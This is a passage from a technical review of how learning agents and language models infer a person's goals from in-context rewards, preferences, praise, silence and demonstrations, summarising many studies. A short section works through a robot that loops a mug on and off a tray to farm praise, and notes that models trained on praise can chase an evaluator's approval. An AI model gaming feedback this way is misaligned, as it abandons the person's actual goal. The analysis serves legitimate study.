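| Watch, Try, Learn | 1 | 42% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,500 | 11% |
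| Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2,500 | 39% |

The reinforcement learning agents started from the policy in the first row, then trained on each new task using only its reward. They needed over 2,000 attempts to perform as well as a policy given one demonstration, and after 2,500 they still performed worse than Watch, Try, Learn. Because they learned by updating their weights, their results do not show what an in-context agent could do with a label and no demonstration.

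The gain from 30% to 42% isn't entirely due to the label either. The second policy also sees the first attempt itself, which can be useful without the label. In a simpler experiment, a two-jointed arm had to reach for one of two objects, and each joint could work in reverse. The demonstration showed which object to reach for, but only the arm's own attempt could reveal which joints were reversed. Zhou and colleagues did not test the second policy with the attempt visible and the label hidden, which would have separated the two effects.

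Their analysis of failures suggests that many attempts taught the robot little about the goal. They sorted both attempts of the camera-based version by outcome. (The counts add up to 103, although the paper gives 100 tasks.)

| First attempt | Second attempt missed | Second attempt went for the wrong object or place | Second attempt succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the right object | 23 | 12 | 15 |
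| Went for the wrong object or place | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Succeeded | 6 | 3 | 20 |

In about half of the cases, the robot moved toward the right object on its first attempt but missed it. The label was "failure" even though the robot had the right goal, so an agent that always switched goals after a failure would have switched to a wrong one. When the robot went for the wrong object or place, the label was as informative as it could be, but the robot corrected the mistake in only 8 of 24 cases and made the same kind of mistake again in 11. Some of these tasks may have been harder.

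Training the policies separately may contribute to this weakness. Wang and colleagues' network learned to choose option 11 because the outer loop rewarded it for what happened afterwards. The first policy in Watch, Try, Learn only imitates, so nothing in its training favors attempts that would make the label more informative. Zhou and colleagues list more informative attempts as a goal for future work.

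### Learning from comparisons

Unlike a preference, a success label requires the principal to decide what counts as success. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) train agents that receive preferences and never observe a reward. They call this in-context preference-based reinforcement learning.

One of their tasks takes place in a dark room of ten by ten squares, where the agent has to find an unmarked goal square. Before it starts, it receives a record of comparisons made in the same room. These come in two forms:

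- In a stepwise comparison, the record shows a square, two possible moves from it, and which move is better. The walk then continues with the better move, and the next comparison follows.
- In a whole-trajectory comparison, the record shows two complete walks and one label saying which is better.

The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In the simplest version, it learns by imitation from $m$ training tasks:

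$$\max_\theta\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log T_\theta(a_i^*\mid s_i,D_i)$$

Here $D_i$ is the record of comparisons for task $i$, $s_i$ is a state, $a_i^*$ is the best action in it, and $T_\theta$ gives the agent's probability for that action. To predict the best action across many tasks, the network has to use the comparisons to work out where the goal is. The method adapts the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, an existing method for agents that receive rewards, by replacing the rewards with preferences.

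The drawback is that someone has to know the best actions in the training tasks. Dong and colleagues therefore developed two variants that train on comparisons alone.

The variant for stepwise comparisons starts from an unknown function $A(s,a\mid D)$ that scores each action. Suppose the agent should choose high-scoring actions without moving too far from random choice, with a number $\beta$ setting how strongly to hold it back. The best policy is then

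$$T(a\mid s,D)=\frac{\exp\big(A(s,a\mid D)/\beta\big)}{Z(s,D)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives $A=\beta\log T+\beta\log Z$. In the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, only the difference between two scores matters, and $Z$ cancels out because it is the same for both actions. The probability that the principal prefers action $a^+$ to action $a^-$ then depends only on the agent's own probabilities for the two actions, and the agent can learn directly from the comparisons without a separate model of the scores:

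$$\max_\theta\sum\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log T_\theta(a^+\mid s,D)-\lambda\log T_\theta(a^-\mid s,D)\big]\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Dong and colleagues added the factor $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1. Without it, the network could do well on this objective by making the rejected action very unlikely and spreading the probability over other bad actions. A smaller $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on raising the probability of the preferred action.

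Whole-trajectory comparisons do not show which steps made one walk better, so the second variant estimates this first. It trains a network $R_\psi$ to assign a reward to every step, such that the preferred walk has the higher total:

$$\max_\psi\sum\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{h}R_\psi(s_h^+,a_h^+\mid D)-\sum_{h}R_\psi(s_h^-,a_h^-\mid D)\Big)$$

These estimated rewards are then used to train an ordinary agent that takes rewards as input. On a new task, $R_\psi$ uses one comparison to estimate the rewards for another recorded walk, and the agent receives that walk with its estimated rewards as input.

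### How the preference-fed agents did

The first test was the dueling bandit, in which an agent picks two options and learns only which one is better. The agent had up to 200 comparisons to find the best of 20 options. The stepwise variant found good options much faster than Double Thompson Sampling, a leading algorithm for this problem. The variant had an advantage because the options' hidden features stayed the same across all tasks, so the network could learn in training which options tend to be good together. Dong and colleagues did not include a reward-fed agent in this test. *Beyond Numeric Rewards* (2024) also uses the dueling bandit, to study language models.

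In the dark room, the agent given rewards generally did best, but the agents given preferences matched it when the record came from a policy that was already good at finding the goal. With stepwise comparisons, the version without best-action labels did about as well as the version with them.

In the third task, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point in space. With stepwise comparisons, the variant without best-action labels did better than even the agent that received rewards. Dong and colleagues suggest that labels of the best action are less informative when movements are continuous. But according to the paper's appendix, the robot observes the position of its target. If so, it has no hidden goal to infer, and this result shows only that an agent can use preferences to learn how to move.

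Whole-trajectory comparisons were harder to learn from. On the robot arm, the variant that estimates rewards still improved on the policies that produced the record when these were poor or mediocre, and it consistently did better than imitating the best actions. It also did better than an agent trained from scratch on the new task for 1,000 attempts.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the preferences themselves. Identifying one square out of 100 takes 6.6 bits of information, and a single label on two walks provides at most 1 bit. The walks also provide information, because a partly competent policy produced them and they tend to lead toward the goal, much like a clumsy demonstration. In stepwise records, the walk follows the preferred moves. A version with the labels removed would show how much the agent can learn from the walks alone, but Dong and colleagues do not report one.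 The dueling bandit is better evidence in this respect, because some of its records compare randomly chosen pairs, where only the labels show which options are good.

A program generated the preferences from a hidden reward, using the Bradley-Terry model. For stepwise comparisons, it calculated how much reward the agent could earn after each move by acting perfectly. A person could work this out for moves in an empty room but would struggle to do so for every small movement of a robot arm. In a small test, GPT-4.1 labeled 100 pairs of walks without error, but it was given the goal square and mostly had to count how often each walk visited it.

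The test tasks were also of the same kind as the training tasks, with new goal squares in the same room. The agent could not choose which comparisons it received, unlike Wang and colleagues' network, which could choose the most informative option.

### Numbers in a language model's prompt

A general-purpose language model can receive scores as text, next to its earlier answers. Whether it learns from them without special training is disputed.

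In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue that scores are enough for a model to improve its answers within an episode. They show a model all its previous attempts at a problem, each with a score, and alternately ask it for something different and for its best answer. They tested this on the Game of 24, where the goal is to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49% when it made 50 independent attempts and 47% when it criticized its own answers in words. It did worse when all the scores were set to zero.

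In this experiment, GPT-4.1 also produced the scores, so they contained nothing about the goal that it could not have worked out itself. In a more relevant test, Song and colleagues asked a model to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and scored each attempt by its overlap with the real abstract. The model kept improving over 200 attempts, while independent attempts and written self-criticism soon stopped helping. The real abstracts were hidden from the model, and the scores were its only source of information about how close it was.

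Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by changing only the scores. Their tasks were two sets of programming problems and ScienceWorld, a text-based game of science experiments. Qwen-3.5-9B did better with a record of its earlier attempts than without one. It improved about as much when the scores were random or missing. When the scores were reversed, so that the worst attempts had the best scores, it improved only slightly less on the programming problems.

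They then showed six models the same five attempts with true, random or reversed scores. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 147 improved with the record, but only 14 did better with true scores than with either random or reversed ones. This measure is strict, since a problem that a model solves equally well with any scores counts as unaffected.

The models' tendency to repeat themselves helps explain the result. When Qwen-3.5-9B was shown no record, 16% of its programs matched one of ten stored attempts. Showing it those attempts without scores raised this to 34%. Marking every attempt as a failure lowered the rate only to about 27%, and telling the model to try something different left it at about 30%. Showing true scores raised the rate at which it repeated its best attempt from 1.8% to 3.0%, and moving that attempt to the end of the record raised it to 13.2%. So the model responds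 to scores in the right direction, but far more to which attempts it sees and where they appear.

When a model is shown a low score alongside the attempt that received it, seeing the attempt makes the model more likely to repeat the behavior. This is a problem for a principal who wants to use low scores to discourage a behavior. Giving the model written summaries of what went wrong, without the attempts themselves, reduced repetition to about 12%.

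The two studies disagree even on ScienceWorld, which both used. Song and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 mini, and Kwon and colleagues with the smaller Qwen model. Kwon and colleagues also showed at most ten attempts at once and tested no very large models, so larger models with longer records may use scores better. However, Song and colleagues set every score to zero, which is a less clean test than randomizing the scores because the model sees all its attempts falsely marked as equally worthless. Anyone who relies on scores to steer a model could run Kwon and colleagues' check by reversing the scores and seeing whether the model's behavior changes.

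An agent must also explore to use scores well. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested language models on bandit tasks and found that they often settled early on a worse option unless the prompt told them to explore.

### Whether training helps

Training can change how a language model uses rewards to choose between options, but it can also make the model greedier, meaning more likely to pick the option that looks best so far. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) compares imitation of an expert algorithm with reinforcement learning on bandit tasks. In earlier work, imitation had improved models' choices, even when rewards were distributed differently than in training, while reinforcement learning had helped less on tasks like those in training. In the paper's own experiments, trained models could develop a greedy bias.

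One likely remedy is to reward the model for a series of attempts, as Duan and colleagues did with their recurrent network. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies this to language models with a method called LaMer. In Minesweeper, the trained model succeeded more often than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its attempts stayed more varied.

Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-TTL*, meta-train a prompt without changing any weights. Gemini 3 Flash plays a text adventure game six times. After each attempt, GPT-5 reads the record and rewrites Gemini's instructions, following a meta-prompt. In the outer loop, another model proposes changes to the meta-prompt, and the system keeps those that lead to better scores across several games.

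On three games that were not part of this process, the player's average score, weighted toward later attempts, was 41% of the maximum. It was 29% with an unoptimized meta-prompt and 23% with no learning between attempts. GPT-5 turns the record into written advice before the player sees it, so these results don't show that the player can learn from numbers alone. However, this method avoids showing the player its own failed attempts, which Kwon and colleagues found hard for a model to ignore.

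These games have a fixed goal, and the score measures progress toward it. The flight recommendation task is a better test of learning what a particular person wants. Training clearly helped on that task, where a small model that had learned almost nothing from the user's choices began to use them after being trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant.

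## What people mean by praise and blame

In most of the experiments with scores and preferences, a program computed the feedback from a hidden reward, so the agent could learn one fixed rule for interpreting it. A person who says "good" may mean at least three different things:

- The "+1" is a reward, and the agent should collect as many as it can.
- The "+1" is a verdict relative to the agent's current behavior. The action was better than what the agent usually does.
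- The "+1" is a message about the goal. The agent should work out what the person wants, given that they praised this action.

Suppose a robot's task is to put a mug on a tray and carry the tray to the kitchen. The principal says "good" when the robot picks up the mug, when it sets the mug on the tray, and when it delivers the tray, which ends the task. Each "good" counts as +1, and the robot discounts praise by a factor of 0.9 per step. Doing the task properly earns $1+0.9+0.81=2.71$. But the robot can lift the mug off the tray again. If the principal praises that too, the robot can earn $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ by putting the mug on the tray and lifting it off forever, without ever delivering the tray.

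A mild scolding would not stop it. Say that lifting the mug off the tray now costs $p$ points. With the mug on the tray, delivering it is worth 1 point, and the loop is worth

$$V=-p+0.9\,(1+0.9\,V)=\frac{0.9-p}{0.19}.$$

The loop remains the better choice until $p$ reaches 0.71.

The other two readings avoid this problem. If praise is a relative verdict, it fades once the robot reliably picks up the mug. If praise is a message, the robot learns that picking up the mug was right and gains nothing from being told again.

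For an agent that adapts in context, much depends on what the outer loop rewards. The recurrent networks of Duan and colleagues learned to maximize the same scores that they observed, which would lead to the loop if the scores were a person's praise. An agent that observes praise but earns its training reward only for reaching the goal has no reason to go around in circles. (Training on the praise itself can also produce models that pursue an evaluator's approval.)

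### Dogs that count treats

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) looked for such loops in people's feedback to find out which reading they have in mind. Participants trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. In the first experiment, 24 dogs each took a single step, and participants rated each step on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback with at least one loop that would benefit a dog that counts treats. For loops that included punishments, the researchers counted only those that the participant's own answers implied a dog would enjoy, so the loops were not the result of mistakes about the size of the rewards.

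Fifteen participants praised the right step and blamed the wrong one, as the message reading predicts. Another sixteen praised any step onto the path, even a step backward. This second pattern also creates loops, but neither theory that Ho and colleagues tested predicts it.

In a later experiment, 180 people each trained one dog that learned from their feedback over ten simulated days. Some dogs maximized their total reward, and others used Bayes' rule to infer the behavior the teacher wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the dogs that inferred the target behavior went into the house consistently. The others often walked back and forth to collect praise. A simulated teacher who praised only the final step and punished wrong ones could teach every type of dog, so the task was possible. Yet the participants did not praise the reward-maximizing dogs any less. The results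 were similar when the dogs never explored at random, and when the learners looked like children.

People also seem to expect others to read blame as a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if both communicate the same thing.

### Praise for the next step

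An agent that treats praise as a message still has to work out what the message is about. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could send positive or negative feedback at any time, and click on an object to show that the feedback was about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback, but 15 people sometimes rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. There was nothing to praise about an empty bowl on a shelf, so they probably meant "pick this up." Sophie's learning algorithm could not represent such a request, so it credited the reward to whatever had just happened.

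All but one participant still managed to teach the task. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most people already favored praise in the first quarter of training, before the robot, Sophie, was behaving correctly. Some said they thought the robot would learn better from praise. A "+1" from a teacher who favors praise is weaker evidence of success than a "−1" is of failure.

Delay also makes it uncertain which action a person is praising or blaming. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that people's feedback typically comes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event that prompted it. The robot in that study chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had taken 6 to 24 more actions by the time the feedback arrived.

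### Praise for getting better

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested whether feedback depends on how well the learner has been doing. Their participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly while avoiding certain squares. They learned beforehand whether their dog was "bad," "alright" or "good" at the task, and then watched it behave that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but unnecessarily long route. The researchers compared the ratings of its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50:

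| The dog's earlier behavior | If people judge only the step | If people judge relative to earlier behavior | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the forbidden squares | Negative | Positive | +9.8 |
| Alright: took the same detour | Negative | About zero | −18.3 |
| Good: took the shortest route | Negative | Negative | −10.8 |

People praised the bad dog and blamed the others for the same step, so they do take earlier behavior into account. But they also punished the alright dog in the middle row for taking the detour, even though it had not become worse. They seem to have both compared the step with the dog's past behavior and judged the step itself.

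MacGlashan and colleagues model feedback as an advantage, which is the difference between the long-run reward $Q$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and the reward $V$ the agent would expect from its current behavior $\pi$:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),\qquad \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a)=0$$

The second equation explains why the loop disappears. An agent that keeps doing what it usually does receives, on average, as much blame as praise, or neither. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore doesn't add up praise. It makes the praised action more likely by changing the agent's weights:

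$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}$$

Here $f$ is the feedback and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges when the feedback equals the advantage.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviors, each in less than two minutes. They compared it with TAMER, an earlier system that treats each piece of feedback as a sample of an action's fixed value. In one test, the trainer praised the TAMER robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and later praised it just once for the same thing. The robot then drove off. The single "+1" was lower than its previous estimate, so it lowered the value of staying below that of moving. Under COACH, any praise makes an action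 more likely. (The comparison is informal, since the only trainer was a researcher who knew how COACH worked.)

Under a pure advantage model, praise should stop once the agent has mastered the task. In another of Ho and colleagues' experiments, a dog performed perfectly for seven simulated days. Praise for its correct intermediate steps declined but was still about 0.43 on a scale with a maximum of 1. In Thomaz and colleagues' study, the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. In both cases, an agent would be wrong to take continued praise as a sign that it was still improving.

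### What silence means

People often don't react at all, and the meaning of their silence varies from person to person. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), people trained a virtual dog to chase rats that approached from different sides of a field. They could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 93 of the 227 training sessions, people usually responded to both right and wrong actions. In 125, they usually rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones. In six, they usually punished wrong actions and ignored right ones, and in the other three they rarely responded at all.

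Loftin and colleagues' model has three numbers. The person misjudges an action with probability $\epsilon$, stays silent after an action they consider right with probability $\mu_+$, and stays silent after one they consider wrong with probability $\mu_-$. This gives

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{right})=(1-\epsilon)\mu_++\epsilon\mu_-,\qquad P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong})=\epsilon\mu_++(1-\epsilon)\mu_-.$$

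Suppose a person misjudges 10% of actions. If they are silent 10% of the time whether they consider an action right or wrong, the probability of silence is 0.10 in both cases and silence contains no information. If they are silent after 10% of the actions they consider right and 90% of those they consider wrong, the probability of silence is 0.18 when the action was right and 0.82 when it was wrong. Silence then lowers the odds that the action was right by a factor of about 4.6, while explicit praise from the same person raises them by a factor of 9.

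The agent can learn a person's feedback habits during the session. Once explicit feedback has shown the right action in some situations, the agent can check how often the person stayed silent after right and wrong actions there, and use those rates to interpret silence in other situations. An algorithm that did this learned the complete task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a simpler one that assumed people respond to nearly everything. In an earlier study, the simpler algorithm learned the complete task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numerical reward.

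The habits also differed between groups of people. Loftin, Peng and colleagues report in *Learning Something from Nothing* that experienced dog trainers, who made up many of the participants in these two studies, were more likely to use only rewards. Online workers recruited without regard to such experience responded to both right and wrong actions in 151 of 178 sessions with a dog. People also changed their habits partway through about 15% of sessions in the first study. An agent meta-trained on a single type of simulated principal could easily learn one fixed interpretation of silence and apply it to everyone.

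### When "yes" and "no" can trade places

In these studies, the agent could at least tell which button meant reward. *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues) studies agents that are not told in advance what any of a person's signals mean. The agent starts with a list of possible tasks and, for each one, works out what every signal so far would have to mean if that task were the right one. Signals assigned the same meaning should resemble each other under the true task, whereas a wrong task would force the agent to give similar signals opposite meanings.

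*Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015) applied this approach to brain signals that occur when a person notices an error. Eight users guided a device to targets on a grid. The system worked out the target and the meaning of the users' brain signals together, and they could use it without first calibrating it.

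This kind of inference can fail even with perfectly consistent signals. Suppose a principal wants one of two cups and responds with the unfamiliar words "ta" and "mo." The robot lifts the left cup and hears "ta," then lifts the right cup and hears "mo." Perhaps the goal is the left cup and "ta" means yes, or perhaps the goal is the right cup and "ta" means no. Both explanations predict the same words every time:

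$$P(\text{words}\mid \text{left},\ \text{ta}=\text{yes})=P(\text{words}\mid \text{right},\ \text{ta}=\text{no})$$

If the robot considers them equally likely at first, it will still do so after a thousand attempts.

A third cup solves the problem, provided that the principal still wants exactly one cup. The third cup is wrong under both remaining explanations, so the word the principal says when the robot lifts it must mean "wrong." The robot lifts it and hears "mo." If the right cup were the goal, "mo" would mean yes, so the goal must be the left cup.

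The same method works for feedback on movement. In a corridor, every step toward one end is a step away from the other, so the robot cannot tell whether a word means "yes, go right" or "no, go left." Stopping in the middle is wrong under both explanations, so if the robot stops there, the principal's reaction shows which word means "no."

Other information can also help the agent tell praise from blame. The agent could first do a task whose goal it already knows. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), the robot learns what a person's instructions mean while receiving a reward or feedback it already understands. In interaction-grounded learning, where an agent has to decode a hidden reward from people's reactions, the agent can assume that success is rare. If an agent acting at random usually fails, the most common reaction probably means failure.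 But with teachers like those in Thomaz and colleagues' study, who mostly gave praise even at the beginning, the agent would mistake praise for blame.

### Conventions learned in training

Meta-training can establish the meaning of signals in advance. In the grid with lemons and plums, Woodward and colleagues trained the assistant together with the informed principal, without specifying how the two should communicate. The two agents could only move around the grid, so they had to develop signals from their movements.

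When each agent could see only the squares next to it, the assistant learned to follow the principal until one of the principal's moves revealed the target. The pair earned 4.7 points per episode, of which the assistant contributed 1.9. In another version, the principal lost points for moving. The assistant already knew the target in half of the episodes, so the principal couldn't tell whether the assistant needed help. The assistant learned to ask by moving into the principal's view when it did not know the target. The principal then moved until it saw the object, and took one more step toward the object only if the assistant should collect it.

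Staying still can also become a signal. In *Training an Interactive Helper* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019), good and bad objects appeared one at a time, and the helper's partner knew which kind was good but the helper did not. This informed agent collected the first object if it was good and stayed still if it was bad, in which case the helper concluded that the other kind was good. The informed agent earned an average of 9.3 points with the helper, compared with 6.0 alone, and made about 4 moves per episode instead of 29.

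Ten people then took the principal's place in the fruit-collecting task and played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone. Excluding the episodes in which the assistant went after the wrong fruit, the average with the assistant was 4.7, about the same as with the principal from training. So the assistants coordinated well with people but sometimes misread their goals.

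Woodward and colleagues attribute this to conventions that the two networks developed together. In the version with limited vision, for example, the agents tended to make the same first move in every episode, but the direction of that move differed between training runs. A person has no way to know such a convention. Someone who paused to think could accidentally signal to the helper that an object is bad. Woodward and colleagues suggest training assistants with a population of partners, so that the assistants cannot rely on one partner's habits.

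### Reactions people don't intend as feedback

People also reveal what they think without meaning to. A researcher quoted by Robohub gives the example of a person putting aside an object a robot has just handed them, which implies it was the wrong object at that moment. Such reactions take no extra effort, but they are ambiguous. The person may need the object in a minute or not at all, and a frown may have nothing to do with the robot.

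*Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) describes ongoing work on how robots can learn from implicit reactions and explicit feedback together. A robot could use an occasional explicit "no" to learn what a particular person's frown means, just as it can use a known reward to learn what an unfamiliar instruction means.

Language models have an advantage because they have already learned that "good" is praise. But that isn't enough to determine whether a user who says "good" after the second of five steps wants them to continue, stop there, or do the same thing again.

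## How much each signal reveals when measured side by side

A fair comparison between signals keeps the task fixed and changes only what the principal provides. Co-Reyes and colleagues made such a comparison with their agent that carries objects between six rooms. Its usual correction names the first subgoal it missed, such as "enter the blue room." In two variants, the agent instead received a compass direction ("goal room is southwest") or a bare verdict ("you are in the wrong room"). These are the average shares of subgoals it completed:

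| Type of correction | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missed subgoal | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| A mix of types | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Compass direction | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Yes-or-no verdict | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The agent completed 0.07 of the subgoals with no corrections, so five verdicts barely helped it. A better agent could have used them to reach 0.6. There are six rooms, and the agent has six attempts, including the one before the first verdict. If it tried a different room each time and remembered the verdicts, it would know where the object was by the sixth attempt. It could then enter that room, pick up the object and leave, which would complete three of the five subgoals.

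The gap between 0.82 and 0.09 therefore reflects both how much information each signal contains and what the agent learned to do with it. One likely reason is that the agent learned by imitating experts who already knew the way. Because these experts never had to search, the agent could learn from them how to obey "enter the blue room" but not how to try rooms one after another.

Co-Reyes and colleagues also replaced the words with a score, the total reward for the attempt. This variant did poorly in the rooms but reasonably well in block pushing. In block pushing, a block that ends a little closer to its target is a slightly better result, so the agent can compare attempts to see which way to go. If the score gave the block's exact final distance from the target, three attempts would be enough to locate the target, as long as their end points were not in a straight line. In the rooms, every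 wrong room is the same kind of failure, so the score probably reveals little about which room to try next.

Corrections in words also had less room to help in block pushing, where the agent reached 0.65 with the instruction alone. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest that scores or preferences may be an alternative to language in tasks with continuous movement like this one. The gap between words and scores therefore depends partly on the task, and a ratio measured in one task may not hold in another.

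### Showing and telling

Several studies compare demonstrations with language by having one player teach another. In *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), pairs of people played ten rounds of a game online. Each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points each. An object's shape determined whether it was worth collecting, and its color determined how much it was worth. The learner could see both but did not know what they meant. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched.

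All the teachers could see what each object was worth, but only half could also see its shape and color. These are the average final scores for the 164 pairs:

| Teaching method | Teacher sees shapes and colors | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chat did not help when the teacher could not see what the learner saw. People who could see the values themselves averaged 168. Teachers who saw the shapes and colors wrote general rules, such as pink being "high positive." Teachers who did not see them had to refer to particular objects, as in "first one was -7," which is of little use in the next round because the objects are different. Demonstrations worked equally well either way, because a teacher can collect the valuable objects without knowing what they look like to the learner.

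The learners scored similarly, at 100 and 98, but differed in what they knew. Sumers and colleagues used each learner's choices to estimate how much they valued each shape, color and combination. Only learners whose chat teacher saw the shapes and colors gave enough weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. Learners who watched demonstrations valued circles in general. This makes sense, because a teacher who collects a pink circle doesn't show whether its color, its shape or both made it valuable. Language also left gaps, since many chat teachers described the best objects immediately but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

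A later paper with the same title, by Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), varied how complicated the lesson was. Objects were now worth +1 or −1 and came in eight kinds, which differed in color, shape and whether they were solid or hollow. In the simplest version, one feature decided the value (for example, all blue objects were good). In a more complex version, solid pink and hollow blue objects were good. After ten rounds, the learners stated the value of each kind.

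Among 208 pairs, learners taught in words knew more of the values than those who watched demonstrations, and their lead grew as the rule became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple, which in an agent would be called a proxy goal. For instance, someone who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and everything else is bad.

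In a second experiment with 284 pairs, some teachers again could not see the objects' features. As in 2020, this badly hurt teaching in words but not teaching by demonstration. Even for the simplest rules, pairs with chat teachers who could not see the features earned less over the ten rounds than pairs who used demonstrations. These chat teachers could have listed the value of every object on the screen, and one did so every round, but most found this too difficult.

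The experiment also measured how hard teachers and learners found the task. For the harder rules, teachers found demonstrations easy to give, but learners found them hard to learn from. With chat, teachers and learners agreed that the task was easy if both could see the features and hard if the teacher could not. About 75% of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score, so these teachers mostly played well and left the learner to figure out why.

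### Artificial teachers and students

People bring a shared language to such games. To remove this advantage, Yu, Goodman and Mu trained neural networks that had to develop their own (*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, 2023). Each object has a color worth between −6 and 6 points and a shape worth between −3 and 3. The teacher network receives these values, which change from game to game, and sends a single message. The student network then receives three objects and has to pick the best.

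In the language version, the teacher's message is up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, and the symbols have no meaning at first. In the demonstration version, the teacher sends two examples, each showing three objects and the one it chose. The two networks train together. After training, the student has to adapt in context, using the message to choose well under values it never encountered in training.

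Yu and colleagues made the task harder by adding more colors and shapes:

| Colors and shapes | Possible sets of values | Better on new sets of values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 36 | Demonstrations |
| 4 of each | 576 | Language |
| 5 of each | 14,400 | Language |
| 6 of each | 518,400 | Language |

Language performed about equally well with four or five colors and as many shapes, and slightly worse with six of each, while demonstrations got steadily worse as the numbers grew. Each example shows only which of three objects is best, whereas a message can describe a color or shape wherever it occurs. The language student did better even with four colors and four shapes, where five examples can form more combinations than there are strings of up to five symbols, so a larger number of possible messages does not explain the result.

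The reason demonstrations won the easiest version is less clear. The two methods did about equally well on the sets of values used in training, and language fell behind only on new ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because 36 possible sets leave only about 29 for training. But a shortage of training data did not always favor demonstrations. In another experiment, where the networks trained on just 5% of the possible sets, the student that received demonstrations did no better than chance. The language student stayed well above chance, even though its teacher used only two different messages. Two messages can convey at most one bit of information, so each must have stood for a broad pattern, such as which colors tend to be good.

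Students also learned more from examples the teacher selected than from random ones. People, too, select what they demonstrate. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked some participants to perform a task on a grid of colored tiles and others to show someone else how to do it. Participants who were teaching returned an average of 1.38 times to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for those only performing the task. They also spent more of their moves on the kinds of tile the learner was unsure about.

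These extra moves are informative if the learner knows they are part of a lesson. A robot that assumes people always demonstrate a task efficiently could mistake the moves for clumsiness or infer that the person likes walking in circles. In the later game by Sumers and colleagues, most teachers just did the task efficiently, perhaps because they had only eight seconds.

### Demonstrations and preferences

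To compare demonstrations with preferences, researchers usually have the robot estimate a reward function. It describes each attempt $\xi$ by a list of features $\Phi(\xi)$, such as the gripper's distance from an obstacle and its height above the table, and assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(\xi)=\omega\cdot\Phi(\xi)$$

The robot then has to learn the weights $\omega$. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use demonstrations to get a rough estimate of the weights, then refine it by asking the person to choose between attempts. They call this method DemPref. Palan and colleagues (2019) introduced an earlier version.

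In simulations, the researchers measured how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, the robot reached a level of accuracy that took many more comparisons without the demonstration:

| Task | Comparisons needed without a demonstration | Comparisons that one demonstration replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 30 | 20 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 35 | 25 |
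| Reaching with a robot arm | 20 | 10 |

On the robot arm, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of producing good demonstrations for this task. Several poor ones can lead the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

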